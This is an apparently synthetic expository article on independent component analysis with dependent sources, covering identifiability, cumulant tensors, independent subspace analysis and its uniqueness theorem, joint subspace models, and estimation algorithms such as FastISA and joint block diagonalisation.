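# Independent Component Analysis with Dependent Sources: Subspace, Variance-Dependent and Topographic Models

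## What does ordinary independent component analysis recover, and why relax independence?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from recordings that mix them. The standard example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of both voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices without knowing the weights. Researchers apply it to brain recordings, sound, photographs and financial data.

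ICA assumes that the hidden signals are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Real signals often violate this assumption, so several families of models weaken it. Independent subspace analysis, also called multidimensional ICA, allows dependence within groups of signals. Variance-dependent models allow the signals' strengths to rise and fall together. Topographic ICA places the signals on a grid, where neighbours may depend on one another and distant signals are nearly independent.

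### The model and its ambiguities

The model is x = As, where the vector x holds n observed variables and s holds n hidden variables, called sources. The mixing matrix A is an n × n matrix that is fixed and invertible but unknown. In terms of the columns of A, the equation is x = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, so each source sᵢ has a direction aᵢ in the space of the data. Subtracting the averages first gives every variable mean zero.

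Hyvärinen and Oja (1999) explain in *Independent Component Analysis* that the scale and order of the sources cannot be determined because only x is observed. Doubling s₁ and halving a₁ leaves the product a₁s₁ unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Each source is usually fixed at variance 1, but its sign remains undetermined. The order is undetermined because the terms of a sum can be rearranged, so any source can be called the first. For a permutation matrix P, the pair AP⁻¹ and Ps produces exactly the same data as A and s.

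These losses are harmless in most applications. Statisticians call A identifiable in this setting if the distribution of x determines A up to the order, scale and sign of its columns.

### Whitening and the missing rotation

Whitening is a routine linear transformation of the data that makes the variables uncorrelated with variance 1. If the covariance matrix of x has the eigendecomposition EDEᵀ, then multiplying x by ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ whitens it. The whitened data still follow the model, with a new mixing matrix Ã. Because both the sources and the whitened data have the identity matrix I as their covariance, ÃÃᵀ = I, so Ã is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). This reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2.

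If two independent sources are each uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, their values fill a square when plotted against each other. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but tilted. ICA then has only one angle left to find, the tilt of the square.

Correlations cannot determine the rotation that remains unknown after whitening. As Hyvärinen (2013) stresses in *Independent component analysis*, if z is white, so is Uz for every orthogonal matrix U, so the components are uncorrelated whatever the rotation. Principal component analysis, an older method based on covariances, therefore cannot identify the rotation either. In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) described ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, since principal components can be independent only "up to the second order".

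Requiring variables to be uncorrelated does not determine their rotation. For example, suppose a pair (y₁, y₂) takes the values (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2) with probability 1/4 each. Both variables have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, but they are dependent, because whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), still with equal probability, so the two coordinates are now independent, like two coin flips. The covariance matrix is the same before and after the rotation, so only the requirement of independence selects the second orientation.

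### What Comon proved

Comon showed in 1994 that if the sources are mutually independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, then A is identifiable up to permutation and scaling of its columns.

Gaussian sources are an exception because their joint density is rotationally symmetric. Two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation gives another pair of independent Gaussians. For Gaussian data, uncorrelatedness already implies independence, so after whitening no information remains to identify the correct rotation.

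Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, state the theorem in a form closer to practice. Suppose the sources meet Comon's conditions and y is an orthogonal transformation of them. If the entries of y are at least pairwise independent, the transformation can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. An analyst who finds a rotation of the whitened data with pairwise independent coordinates has therefore found the sources.

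### Cumulants

Testing independence directly requires comparing whole probability distributions, but cumulants break the comparison into individual numbers. The cumulants of order d are the d-th partial derivatives at t = 0 of the function K(t) = log E[exp(t₁s₁ + … + tₙsₙ)], where s₁, …, sₙ are the sources and E denotes the expected value. The cumulant tensor of order d is the array that holds them all. The first-order entries are the means, and the second-order entries are the covariances. For uncorrelated sources with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth-order entry with indices (i, i, i, i) is E[sᵢ⁴] − 3, known as the kurtosis, and the entry with indices (i, i, j, j), for i ≠ j, is E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] − 1.

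All of these tensors are diagonal when the sources are independent. Independence makes the expected value of the product exp(t₁s₁) · exp(t₂s₂) · … equal to the product of the separate expected values. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which each term contains only one of the t's. Differentiating the sum with respect to two different t's gives zero, so every entry that mixes different sources is zero.

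Conversely, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) state in *Beyond independent component analysis* that the sources are independent if all off-diagonal entries vanish at every order from two upwards and K is finite near zero, which is a mild condition.

This turns ICA into an algebra problem. After whitening, the cumulant tensor of the data is the source tensor in rotated coordinates, and ICA looks for the rotation that makes it diagonal again. JADE, an algorithm from 1993, does this with the fourth-order tensor. This also explains the Gaussian exception, because all cumulants of a Gaussian above order two are zero, and a tensor of zeros is diagonal under every rotation.

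### Dependence that ICA leaves behind

Comon's theorem assumes that independent sources exist, but Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) point out in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* that there may be no linear transformation that makes the components of the observed data independent. This is unsurprising given how many conditions independence imposes. For ten variables, the fourth-order cumulant tensor has 715 distinct entries, of which only 10 lie on the diagonal. Independence requires the other 705 to be zero, along with the off-diagonal entries at every other order. A rotation in ten dimensions has only 45 free parameters, which will rarely be enough to meet these conditions unless independent sources generated the data.

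In that case, an ICA algorithm still returns the components that are as independent as a linear map can make them, but they may remain far from independent.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) measured how much dependence ICA removes from small patches of natural images in *Natural Image Coding in V1*. They used multi-information, the sum of the coefficients' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, which is zero exactly when the coefficients are independent. Nearly all of the reduction came from decorrelation. The extra reduction from ICA, compared with a randomly chosen decorrelating transformation, was 3.20% of the total for colour images and 2.39% for grey ones.

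Eichhorn and colleagues showed in a second test that the ICA coefficients of real images are clearly dependent, so the small gain does not mean that decorrelation had left little dependence to remove. They shuffled each ICA coefficient separately across many patches, which preserves each coefficient's distribution but destroys any dependence between coefficients. They then transformed the shuffled data back into the randomly decorrelated coordinates. If the coefficients had been independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution in these coordinates. But the distribution went from sharply peaked for the real patches to almost exactly Gaussian for the shuffled data, as one expects when many independent quantities add up.

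A spherical distribution, meaning one that every rotation leaves unchanged, described the patches better than the ICA model did. Its average log-loss on colour images was 1.67 bits per component, against 1.78 for ICA (lower is better), even though it had only two free parameters and the ICA model had more than ten thousand. Images do have some preferred directions, because the ICA directions beat random ones by a small but reliable margin, and in a truly spherical distribution all rotations would perform equally. But the joint dependence among the coefficients evidently matters more to the fit than the choice of directions.

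One physical explanation is that objects in a scene typically combine by occlusion, with a nearer object hiding what lies behind it, so the scene is not a sum of independent patterns (*On the Suitable Domain for SVM Training in Image Coding*, 2013).

Brain recordings suit the model better because electrical potentials add up at the scalp, but independence is still only approximate. Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, ran 22 separation algorithms on thirteen 71-channel scalp recordings and measured the mutual information that remained between pairs of components. They thought the true sources were probably not perfectly independent. However, the algorithms that left less dependence tended to return more components whose scalp pattern matched a single current source, so seeking independence was still useful.

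Some of the dependence left after ICA may come from estimation error. *Analysis of Residual Dependencies of Independent Components Extracted from fMRI Data* points to noise and the limited number of observations, which make higher-order statistics inaccurate. Better data would remove this part, but not the dependence in the sources themselves. Sasaki (2015), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, argues that the dependencies ICA cannot remove often hold rich information beyond the components.

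Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, take the same view and add a practical reason for building the dependence into the model instead of measuring it afterwards. Images seem to have more plausible components than an algorithm can estimate at once. Ordinary ICA returns an arbitrary subset of them, which varies with the starting point.

### Energy correlation

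The dependence that matters most below is energy correlation. Engineers call the square of a signal its energy, and two sources have an energy correlation when their squares are correlated. The sources themselves may still be uncorrelated, so ordinary correlation does not detect this dependence.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a simple way to produce it. Let s₁ = σz₁ and s₂ = σz₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is a random scale, independent of both, that the two sources share. Suppose σ² equals 0 or 2 with equal chance. Then E[σ²] = 1 and E[σ⁴] = (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the rest follows:

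- The variance of each source is E[σ²] · 1 = 1.
- The covariance of the sources is E[σ²] · E[z₁] · E[z₂] = 0.
- The covariance of their squares is E[σ⁴] − E[σ²]² = 2 − 1 = 1, which is the variance of σ².

Both sources are zero half of the time, and both can be nonzero the other half. If z₁ and z₂ are coin flips with values 1 and −1, the size of one source determines the size of the other, but its sign gives no information about the other's sign. In the four-point example above, by contrast, one variable is nonzero only when the other is zero, and the covariance of the squares is −1.

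The shared scale makes the (1, 1, 2, 2) entry of the cumulant tensor 1, whereas independence would require 0, so Comon's theorem does not apply. Shared scales are also common outside constructed examples. Mesters and Zwiernik mention stock returns, whose variances often depend on common factors.

How much this limits recovery depends on the rest of the distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian, the pair (s₁, s₂) has a spherical distribution, so no method can recover the two directions from it. If they are not Gaussian, the distribution changes under rotation and so contains some information about the directions. The covariance of the squares is 1 in both cases, so an energy correlation alone does not determine what can be recovered.

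### What a weaker model can aim for

Some models are still meant to recover single directions, the columns of A up to order and scale, but assume less than independence. Ribot and colleagues show that pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source never changes the expected value of another, is enough to recover these directions when the sources are sufficiently general.

Independent subspace analysis recovers subspaces instead of single directions. It assumes that groups of sources are independent of one another but allows any dependence within a group. Any invertible linear map within a group then yields an equally good set of sources, so the data can determine only the subspace spanned by that group's columns of the mixing matrix. Even this requires the group to be irreducible, meaning that no such map splits it into independent parts.

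Topographic ICA aims to recover both the directions of the components and their arrangement on a grid, where components with strongly correlated energies should end up close together. Ordinary ICA recovers no such arrangement, because if the sources are independent, there is no reason to place any one of them next to another.

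## What can be recovered when sources are independent only between groups?

Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, arrived at independent subspace analysis by restating ordinary ICA. ICA leaves the length and sign of a column aᵢ ambiguous, but it can determine the line through the origin along aᵢ, which rescaling does not change. Cardoso showed that the ICA model is uniquely identifiable when described by these lines, which are one-dimensional subspaces. Independent subspace analysis generalises this by allowing subspaces with more dimensions.

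Cardoso applied the idea to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A single source aᵢsᵢ always reaches the electrodes in the same proportions, given by aᵢ. Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, cites a model of the heart as an electric dipole that rotates in space. In this model the proportions change during each beat, so one heart needs several dimensions. Lahat also mentions brain responses that start and stop at similar times, which makes their energies dependent. The dimension of a multidimensional component need not equal the number of physical sources behind it, and splitting the component into single sources may have no physical meaning.

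### The subspace model and its ambiguity

The equation is still x = As, but the n sources now form m independent groups S₁, …, Sₘ with sizes k₁, …, kₘ that add up to n. If Aⱼ denotes the columns of A that belong to group j, then

x = A₁S₁ + … + AₘSₘ.

For any invertible kⱼ × kⱼ matrix L, AⱼSⱼ = (AⱼL⁻¹)(LSⱼ). The new sources LSⱼ depend only on Sⱼ, so they are still independent of every other group. The old and new sources therefore fit the model equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish them. For a group of size 1, L is a single number, which gives the usual ambiguity of scale and sign. For a larger group, L can also mix the sources within the group, for example by rotating or shearing them.

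The order of the groups is ambiguous too, but only groups of equal size can be exchanged. If the sizes are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the two pairs can be swapped, while the single source and the group of three are identifiable by their size. The freedom to reorder equal-sized groups and to apply an invertible map within each group is called the block ambiguity.

Whitening reduces this freedom. If Sⱼ has identity covariance, then LSⱼ has covariance LLᵀ, which is the identity only if L is orthogonal. *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* gives the same reduction for complex-valued signals, with unitary matrices in place of orthogonal ones.

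The ambiguity does not affect the subspace spanned by the columns of Aⱼ or the group's contribution to the data, xⱼ = AⱼSⱼ. If Bⱼ denotes the rows of A⁻¹ that belong to group j, then xⱼ = AⱼBⱼx. Replacing Aⱼ by AⱼL⁻¹ changes Bⱼ to LBⱼ, so the product AⱼBⱼ stays the same. An analyst can therefore remove the mother's heartbeat from a recording of an unborn child's heart without choosing axes inside the mother's subspace.

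Counting parameters shows how much of the rotation the data determine. In four whitened dimensions, a rotation has 4 · 3/2 = 6 free parameters. If the sources form two independent pairs, the data leave one angle undetermined within each pair's plane, so they determine 4 of the 6 parameters. Those 4 specify one plane, and the other is its orthogonal complement. In general, for groups of sizes kᵢ, the data determine Σ kᵢkⱼ parameters, summed over all pairs of groups. With ten dimensions and groups of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, they determine 39 of the 45 parameters.

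### Why independence between groups is not enough

The model so far has a trivial solution in which all n sources form one group. There is then no other group for them to depend on, so every random vector satisfies the model and any invertible matrix is a valid answer.

Fixing the group sizes in advance does not fully solve this problem. If four sources are all independent and an analyst asks for two groups of two, the sources can be paired in three valid ways, which span different planes. If the sources instead consist of one independent source and an inseparable group of three, no division into pairs is valid. An algorithm will still return two pairs that are as independent as possible, but a different algorithm may return different pairs.

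*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) proposed leaving the group sizes open and requiring every group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear map splits it into independent parts. Four independent sources must then form four groups of size 1, which rules out the three competing ways to pair them.

Dependent sources can be reducible. The four-point pair from the previous section is dependent, but rotating it by 45 degrees makes its coordinates independent, so it separates into two groups of size 1.

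The pair with a shared scale, by contrast, is irreducible when z₁ and z₂ are coin flips. Both sources are then zero with probability 1/2, and otherwise each is √2 or −√2. The pair is already white, so only rotations need checking. If two rotated coordinates were independent, the probabilities that each is zero would multiply to 1/2. But the product is 9/16 after a rotation by 45 degrees (or an equivalent angle) and 1/4 at every other angle, so no rotation makes them independent and the pair has to stay together as a plane.

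Every random vector can be decomposed into irreducible groups. If the vector can be split, one splits it, then keeps splitting the parts until none can be split further. The process must end because each split produces parts of lower dimension.

This generality means that the decomposition may be uninformative. If the whole vector is irreducible, the only valid decomposition is a single group that contains every component. Any spherical distribution that is not Gaussian is irreducible, because Gaussian distributions are the only spherical ones whose perpendicular coordinates are independent. For example, the spherical model that Eichhorn and colleagues fitted to image patches would yield one group as large as the patch.

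### The uniqueness theorem

Irreducibility is enough to make the decomposition unique, apart from the block ambiguity. Theis states that if x has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component, then x can be decomposed into independent irreducible groups, and any two such decompositions differ only in the order of the groups and by an invertible linear map inside each group.

Earlier uniqueness results covered groups of equal size. Gutch and Theis sketched a proof for groups of any size in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007), and described the general question as previously open.

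By the theorem, the group sizes can be recovered as well as the subspaces, because an invertible map cannot change a group's dimension. An analyst who knew the exact distribution would therefore not have to guess whether the data contain pairs or triples. In a finite sample, estimated dependences are never exactly zero, so an algorithm has to treat small ones as zero, and the cutoff it uses can change the group sizes it reports.

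### How the proof works

Theis reduces the theorem to a claim about a single group. If a linear map extracts an irreducible part X from the data, and X is independent of the rest, then X must be one of the groups Sⱼ, up to an invertible map. Applying this claim to every group in a second decomposition matches the two decompositions group by group.

To prove the claim, Theis sorts the groups by size and reduces the problem to two groups, S₁ and a smaller group S₂. The extracted part X has the same dimension as S₁ and the form X = M₁S₁ + M₂S₂. Theis uses linear algebra to show that the square matrix M₁ is invertible. The harder step is to show that M₂ = 0, so that X contains nothing of S₂. Theis does this with characteristic functions.

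The characteristic function of a random vector s is E[exp(i t·s)], where i is the imaginary unit and t is a real vector. Let φ be its logarithm. If the groups are independent, φ is a sum φ₁(t₁) + … + φₘ(tₘ) with one term per group, so any second derivative that involves two different groups is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is therefore block-diagonal. Single sources are independent exactly when this Hessian is diagonal everywhere. Theis used this fact in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* to give a simpler proof of Comon's theorem.

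The Hessian also gives a short argument for groups when the data are white. Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q turns the groups S into new groups Y = QS that are also independent and irreducible. Suppose also that one old group, S₁, contributes to two new groups, Y₁ and Y₂, through the blocks Q₁₁ and Q₂₁ of Q. Let V₁ be the row space of Q₁₁, which contains the directions of S₁ that enter Y₁, and define V₂ similarly from Q₂₁. Since Q is invertible, V₁ and V₂ together span the whole space of S₁.

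The chain rule relates the Hessians of Y and S. For the blocks that belong to Y₁ and S₁, it gives

H(t₁)Q₁₁ = Q₁₁G(u), with u = Q₁₁ᵀt₁ + Q₂₁ᵀt₂,

where H is the Hessian block of Y₁ and G is that of S₁. Changing t₂ moves u along V₂ but leaves the left side unchanged. So the second derivatives of φ₁ that involve a direction in V₁ do not change as u moves along V₂. By symmetry, those that involve a direction in V₂ do not change as u moves along V₁. This leaves two possibilities:

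- **V₁ and V₂ have a direction in common.** The second derivatives that involve this direction are then constant everywhere. A logarithm with this property is quadratic along the direction, which means that S₁ contains a Gaussian component independent of the rest. The theorem excludes such components.
- **V₁ and V₂ have no direction in common.** Because Q is orthogonal, V₁ and V₂ are then perpendicular, and φ₁ is the sum of one function on V₁ and another on V₂. S₁ therefore splits into two independent parts, which contradicts its irreducibility.

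So each old group contributes to only one new group, and the same argument holds for more than two new groups. Applying it from Y to S shows that each new group receives contributions from only one old group. The groups therefore match one to one, the matching blocks of Q are square and orthogonal, and all other blocks are zero.

Comon's theorem is the case in which every group has size 1. A single source cannot split into smaller parts, so only Gaussian sources need to be excluded. For larger groups, the irreducibility assumption rules out splitting.

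The logarithm of the characteristic function does not exist where that function is zero. *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (Theis, Kawanabe and Müller, 2011) handles this in a closely related proof by writing the equations for the characteristic function itself and using logarithms only locally. The proof also shows that the covariance must be finite because this guarantees that the characteristic function has the second derivatives that the argument uses.

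### What happens to Gaussian sources

Gaussian sources need separate treatment because, as in ordinary ICA, any rotation of independent Gaussians with equal variance gives another set of independent Gaussians. Every source in these sets is one-dimensional and therefore irreducible, so we cannot use irreducibility to choose between the sets.

The solution is to keep all the Gaussian sources together as one subspace. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller divide the data into a Gaussian part and a part independent of it, which they call non-Gaussian. They prove that this division is unique if and only if the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension. Suppose s₁ is not Gaussian but g₁ and g₂ are, and all three are independent. If an analyst reserves two dimensions for the non-Gaussian part, both the plane of s₁ and g₁ and the plane of s₁ and g₂ qualify. With one dimension, the only choice is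 the line of s₁.

Theis and colleagues give an equivalent test for whether the non-Gaussian part is small enough. It must contain no Gaussian component that is independent of the rest of that part. A Gaussian component can stay if it depends on the other components there.

They also tested whether an algorithm can find the minimal dimension from samples. They first ran it on purely Gaussian data to measure how much non-Gaussian structure appears by chance, then counted only the directions in the test data whose non-Gaussianity exceeded the 95th percentile of those chance values. Over seven kinds of artificial mixture with 100 runs each, the estimate was off by one dimension in 1% of the runs and correct in the rest. These mixtures satisfied the model exactly, so the result does not show how well the method works on data that satisfy it only approximately.

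Theis combines the two results into a theorem for any data with finite covariance. One first separates the Gaussian part and then decomposes the remainder into irreducible groups. The result is unique up to the block ambiguity, where the Gaussian part counts as one more group and any invertible map is allowed within it. If there is only one Gaussian source, this map is a change of scale, which is why Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian source but not two.

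### An algebraic version

The same question can be stated algebraically using cumulant tensors. Garrote-López and Stephenson study it under the name partitioned ICA, which also covers models that place extra conditions on the sources inside a group. If the groups are independent, every cumulant whose indices come from more than one group is zero, so the tensors are block-diagonal. For two pairs of sources, the fourth-order tensor has 35 distinct entries. Five belong to each pair, and the other 25 must be zero, compared with 31 in ordinary ICA.

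Recovering the groups then means finding the rotations that preserve this pattern of zeros. Garrote-López and Stephenson proved a uniqueness theorem that uses a single cumulant tensor of any order r ≥ 3. They assume that the data are white, that the tensor is block-diagonal with generic values inside the blocks, and that each block of the rotation matrix is either zero or full rank. Under these conditions, a rotation preserves the pattern only if it permutes groups of equal size and acts as an orthogonal map inside each group. They prove this by writing the tensor as a polynomial and comparing the blocks of its Hessian, which leads to the same kind of equation as the characteristic function does.

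This theorem does not require the groups to be fully independent, because it uses only the zeros in one tensor. But it takes the partition as given, whereas irreducibility determines the group sizes. It also places a condition on the blocks of an unknown matrix, so an analyst cannot check that condition in advance.

The condition on the blocks is needed because a nonzero matrix can be singular, whereas a nonzero number is always invertible. Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Comon's theorem rests on this older result. The generalisation to random vectors replaces nonzero weights with invertible matrices, so it gives no such guarantee when a matrix is singular but not zero.

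Garrote-López and Stephenson illustrate the gap with a 4 × 4 orthogonal matrix whose diagonal entries are −1/2 and whose other entries are all 1/2. If the old groups are (s₁, s₂) and (s₃, s₄), each of its four 2 × 2 blocks is singular. The new sources y₁, …, y₄ satisfy

- y₁ + y₂ = s₃ + s₄ and y₃ + y₄ = s₁ + s₂,
- y₁ − y₂ = −(s₁ − s₂) and y₃ − y₄ = −(s₃ − s₄).

The matrix exchanges the sums of the two pairs and reverses the signs of their differences, so each new pair mixes both old ones. The new pairs are still independent of each other if, in each old pair, the sum is independent of the difference. But an old pair with this property is reducible, because its sum and difference are independent parts. For fully independent groups, irreducibility therefore rules out this example without any condition on the blocks. With only one tensor, some condition is still necessary, because the cumulants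 of one order can split into separate parts even when the distribution does not.

Individual sources cannot be recovered when the model allows every kind of dependence within a group, but extra conditions on that dependence can also make them recoverable. Garrote-López and Stephenson consider tensors of even order in which an entry can be nonzero only if each index appears an even number of times, as in (1, 1, 2, 2). If the entries also meet an inequality that distinguishes the sources, the sources can be recovered up to order and sign, again provided that the blocks are zero or of full rank.

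### Linked datasets

Analysing several related datasets together can identify subspaces that could not be identified from any one of them alone. Lahat and Jutten (2019), in *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, consider K datasets, such as recordings of several people during the same task. Each dataset has its own mixing matrix, so x⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾s⁽ᵏ⁾ for k = 1, …, K. Group j in one dataset may depend on group j in the others, but it is independent of every group i ≠ j in every dataset.

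To isolate the effect of these links, Lahat and Jutten assume that all sources are Gaussian and that successive samples are independent. The only useful statistic in a single dataset is then its covariance matrix, which does not determine the rotation. Two datasets also have a matrix of covariances between them. Suppose each dataset has two white sources, the first with a correlation of 0.8 with its counterpart in the other dataset and the second with a correlation of 0.3. Rotating the sources generally introduces covariances between different sources across the datasets, and only the correct directions remove them. If both correlations were 0.8, applying the same rotation to both datasets would not change any covariance, so the directions could not be recovered.

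Two datasets never contain irreducible Gaussian groups with more than one dimension. After whitening, one rotation per dataset can always diagonalize their cross-covariance matrix, so every Gaussian group splits into single sources. With three datasets there are three such matrices, and three rotations usually cannot diagonalize them all. For a group of size 2, this would require three angles to satisfy six equations.

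For example, suppose that each source in a pair has correlation 0.5 with its counterpart between datasets 1 and 2, and also between datasets 2 and 3. Suppose also that the first source in dataset 1 has correlation 0.3 with the second source in dataset 3, that the second source in dataset 1 has correlation −0.3 with the first source in dataset 3, and that all other correlations are zero. The cross-correlation matrices for datasets 1 and 2 and for datasets 2 and 3 stay diagonal only if all three datasets are rotated in the same way, apart from signs. No such rotation makes the matrix for datasets 1 and 3 diagonal, so the pair is irreducible in the joint model, even though it consists of two independent Gaussians in each dataset.

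Lahat and Jutten characterised every case in which this joint model fails to identify the subspaces. They assume invertible mixing matrices, groups that keep the same size in every dataset, and covariance blocks between datasets that are either zero or invertible. If none of the blocks is zero, identification fails only when two groups have the same size and equivalent covariances, meaning that one invertible map per dataset turns all the covariances of one group into those of the other. The two equal correlations of 0.8 are the simplest case. When some blocks are zero, the same failure can occur within a subset of the datasets. Identification also fails if two single sources in one dataset are uncorrelated with all the other datasets, because the links between datasets give no information about them.

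Under these assumptions, groups of different sizes are therefore never confused with each other, and groups of the same size can be confused only if their covariances also match. This guarantee assumes noise-free data. If the noise level also has to be estimated, Lahat and Jutten note that two datasets are never enough, and whether more suffice depends on the noise model and the group sizes.

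## How are independent subspaces found in practice?

The uniqueness theorem applies to an exact distribution, but an analyst has only a sample. After whitening, the task is to choose an orthogonal matrix W so that the outputs y = Wx fall into groups Y₁, …, Yₘ that are as independent as possible. The mutual information between the groups measures the remaining dependence:

I(Y₁, …, Yₘ) = H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₘ) − H(y).

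Here H is the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Rotating the data does not change H(y), so the best W minimises the sum of the group entropies. However, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues note in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* that estimating multidimensional entropies takes a lot of computation.

Three common methods avoid estimating entropies. Maximum likelihood assumes a formula for the density of each group. Joint block diagonalisation uses matrices of moments. The third method runs ordinary ICA and then sorts its outputs into groups.

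### Maximum likelihood with spherical groups

Independence between groups does not restrict the distribution within a group, so by itself it does not define a likelihood. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, looked for subspaces whose projections have independent norms (lengths). The corresponding statistical model gives each group a spherical density, which depends only on the norm.

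Let wᵢ be row i of W, written as a column vector, and let x₁, …, x_K be the samples. The squared norm of sample k in group j is rⱼₖ² = Σ (wᵢᵀxₖ)², summed over the rows i that belong to the group. The log-likelihood in Hyvärinen and Hoyer's *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* is then

log L(W) = Σₖ Σⱼ log p(rⱼₖ²) + K log |det W|,

where p is the density inside a group, written as a function of the squared norm. The last term is zero for an orthogonal W. One density they suggest is log p(r²) = −αr + β, a multidimensional version of the exponential distribution. With this choice, maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum of all the norms.

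An orthogonal W preserves the squared length of each sample, so it can only change how that squared length is divided among the groups. Suppose there are two groups and a sample has squared length 4. If one group receives all of it, the norms are 2 and 0, and their sum is 2. If the groups share it equally, both norms are √2, and their sum is about 2.83. The likelihood is therefore higher for subspaces in which only a few groups are active in any one sample.

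The spherical assumption simplifies the problem by replacing an unknown density in several dimensions with a function of one number. Rotations within a group then leave the likelihood exactly unchanged, in line with the block ambiguity. But the assumption restricts how the sources in a group can depend on each other. For a pair with the exponential density and unit variances, the covariance of the squares is 2/3, so the two sources tend to be active together. Assuming only that the groups are independent of each other would also allow this covariance to be zero or negative.

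A poor choice of p can lead to the wrong subspaces even when the groups are spherical. Suppose two independent pairs are each uniformly distributed on a circle of radius √2. In the true subspaces both norms always equal √2, so their sum is 2.83, the largest possible when the squared norms add up to 4. The exponential density would then give the true subspaces the lowest likelihood. Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose a density that favours sparse norms because image data have sparse norms in practically every subspace.

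Gradient methods for this likelihood are slow, so Hyvärinen and Köster (2006), in *FastISA*, derived a faster update. With q = Σ (wᵢᵀx)² over the group that contains row j, each step replaces wⱼ by

E[x(wⱼᵀx)g(q)] − E[g(q) + 2(wⱼᵀx)²g′(q)]wⱼ,

and then makes the rows of W orthogonal again. They took g to be the derivative of √(q + 0.1). They proved that the error between groups shrinks quadratically near a solution, so an error of 0.01 falls to the order of 0.0001 in one step. The proof does not require spherical groups.

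In Hyvärinen and Köster's simulations, local optima were a more serious problem than speed. They drew 50,000 samples of 40 Gaussian variables, divided the variables into ten groups of four, and multiplied each group by its own random scale. The algorithm usually converged in 5 to 15 steps, but from random starting points it always reached a local optimum instead of the correct solution. When started at the correct solution plus some noise, it succeeded in only 6 of 15 runs. These data had spherical groups of the assumed size, so a wrong group size cannot explain the failures. Hyvärinen and Köster suspected that the model itself caused the local optima, because the earlier gradient method had also reached them.

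### Joint block diagonalisation

One can use cumulants to find the groups without assuming a density. Theis fixes two whitened variables, xᵢ and xⱼ, and puts the fourth-order cumulants with indices (i, j, a, b) into a matrix with row a and column b. Each entry is E[xᵢxⱼxₐx_b] minus the value this expectation would have for Gaussian data. For n variables, repeating this for every i and j gives n(n + 1)/2 distinct n × n matrices, so ten variables give 55 matrices.

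All these matrices are block-diagonal for the sources, because the sources' cumulant tensor is block-diagonal. Mixing combines the matrices and rotates them all in the same way. Joint block diagonalisation is the search for one orthogonal matrix E that makes EᵀMₖE block-diagonal for every matrix Mₖ computed from the data.

A single symmetric matrix is not enough to find larger blocks, because some rotation always makes it fully diagonal. Larger blocks appear only when no single rotation makes all the matrices diagonal. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries 1 and −1 is diagonal, while the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere needs a rotation by 45 degrees. No rotation makes both diagonal, so their two coordinates form a block.

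If the variances of the sources change over time, the covariance matrices of successive parts of a recording can replace the cumulant matrices, as Cai and Li (2020) explain in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) also block-diagonalises a set of covariance matrices.

With estimated matrices, an analyst who knows the group sizes can minimise the sum of the squared entries outside the blocks. *Solving General Joint Block Diagonalization Problem via Linearly Independent Eigenvectors* (2017) treats the harder case in which the number and sizes of the groups are unknown. One then looks for as many blocks as possible while tolerating small entries outside them. Without this tolerance, the only solution for noisy matrices would be a single block containing everything.

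Theis handles unknown sizes in three steps:

1. Rotate two coordinates at a time until the matrices are as close to diagonal as possible, as in JADE.
2. Average the rotated matrices and set every entry below a threshold to zero.
3. Reorder the coordinates so that the remaining entries gather in blocks along the diagonal, and read off the block sizes.

The first step, ordinary joint diagonalisation, can find the blocks even though it ignores them. If the matrices are already block-diagonal, rotating two coordinates from different blocks by an angle with sine ε lowers the sum of the squared diagonal entries by 2ε²(1 − ε²) Σ(aₖ − bₖ)², where aₖ and bₖ are the two coordinates' diagonal entries in matrix k. Mixing the two blocks therefore makes the matrices less diagonal, unless aₖ = bₖ in every matrix. Theis states that a correct block solution is a local optimum of joint diagonalisation if each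 block is as diagonal as possible. There may be other local optima, so the algorithm may not reach the correct one.

In a test with 100 noisy matrices of size 40 × 40, the algorithm recovered all ten block sizes, which ranged from 1 to 6. It did less well on matrices estimated from data. With 10,000 samples of ten sources in groups of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, it split one of the pairs into two single sources. Theis found the result quite sensitive to the threshold. In a simpler problem with two Gaussian sources, one uniform source and one dependent pair, the method separated the Gaussian part almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs of 100,000 samples each.

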